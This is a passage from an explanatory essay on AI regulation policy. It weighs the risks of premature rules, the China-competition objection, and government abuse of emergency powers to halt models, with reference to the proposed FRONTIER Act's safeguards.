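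Rules can also come too early. Amodei says Anthropic preferred transparency laws in 2023 and 2024 because nobody knew exactly how the risks would appear, so detailed requirements might have missed the important ones. Flexible rules reduce this problem, but they give officials more discretion. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia applies the same reasoning to bans on state regulation, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

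Trump has argued that strict rules could let China catch up. This objection is strongest against long delays, because American law can't bind Chinese developers. It is weaker against audits, whistleblower protection or a duty to keep published promises, which would take little time. Amodei responds to this concern by proposing tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, so that American companies can be more careful without losing their lead.

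The government might also abuse a power to halt models. The Pentagon banned Anthropic in February after a dispute, so the company has reason to fear giving the executive branch a fast way to shut it down. Bullock thought this could justify weaker emergency powers even for someone who takes safety seriously. The FRONTIER Act would require written findings, expiry dates and court review, and the Commerce secretary would have to justify an order at any hearing. But a hostile administration could still issue a provisional order against a company it disliked, and 45 days might be long enough for a rival to overtake that company.
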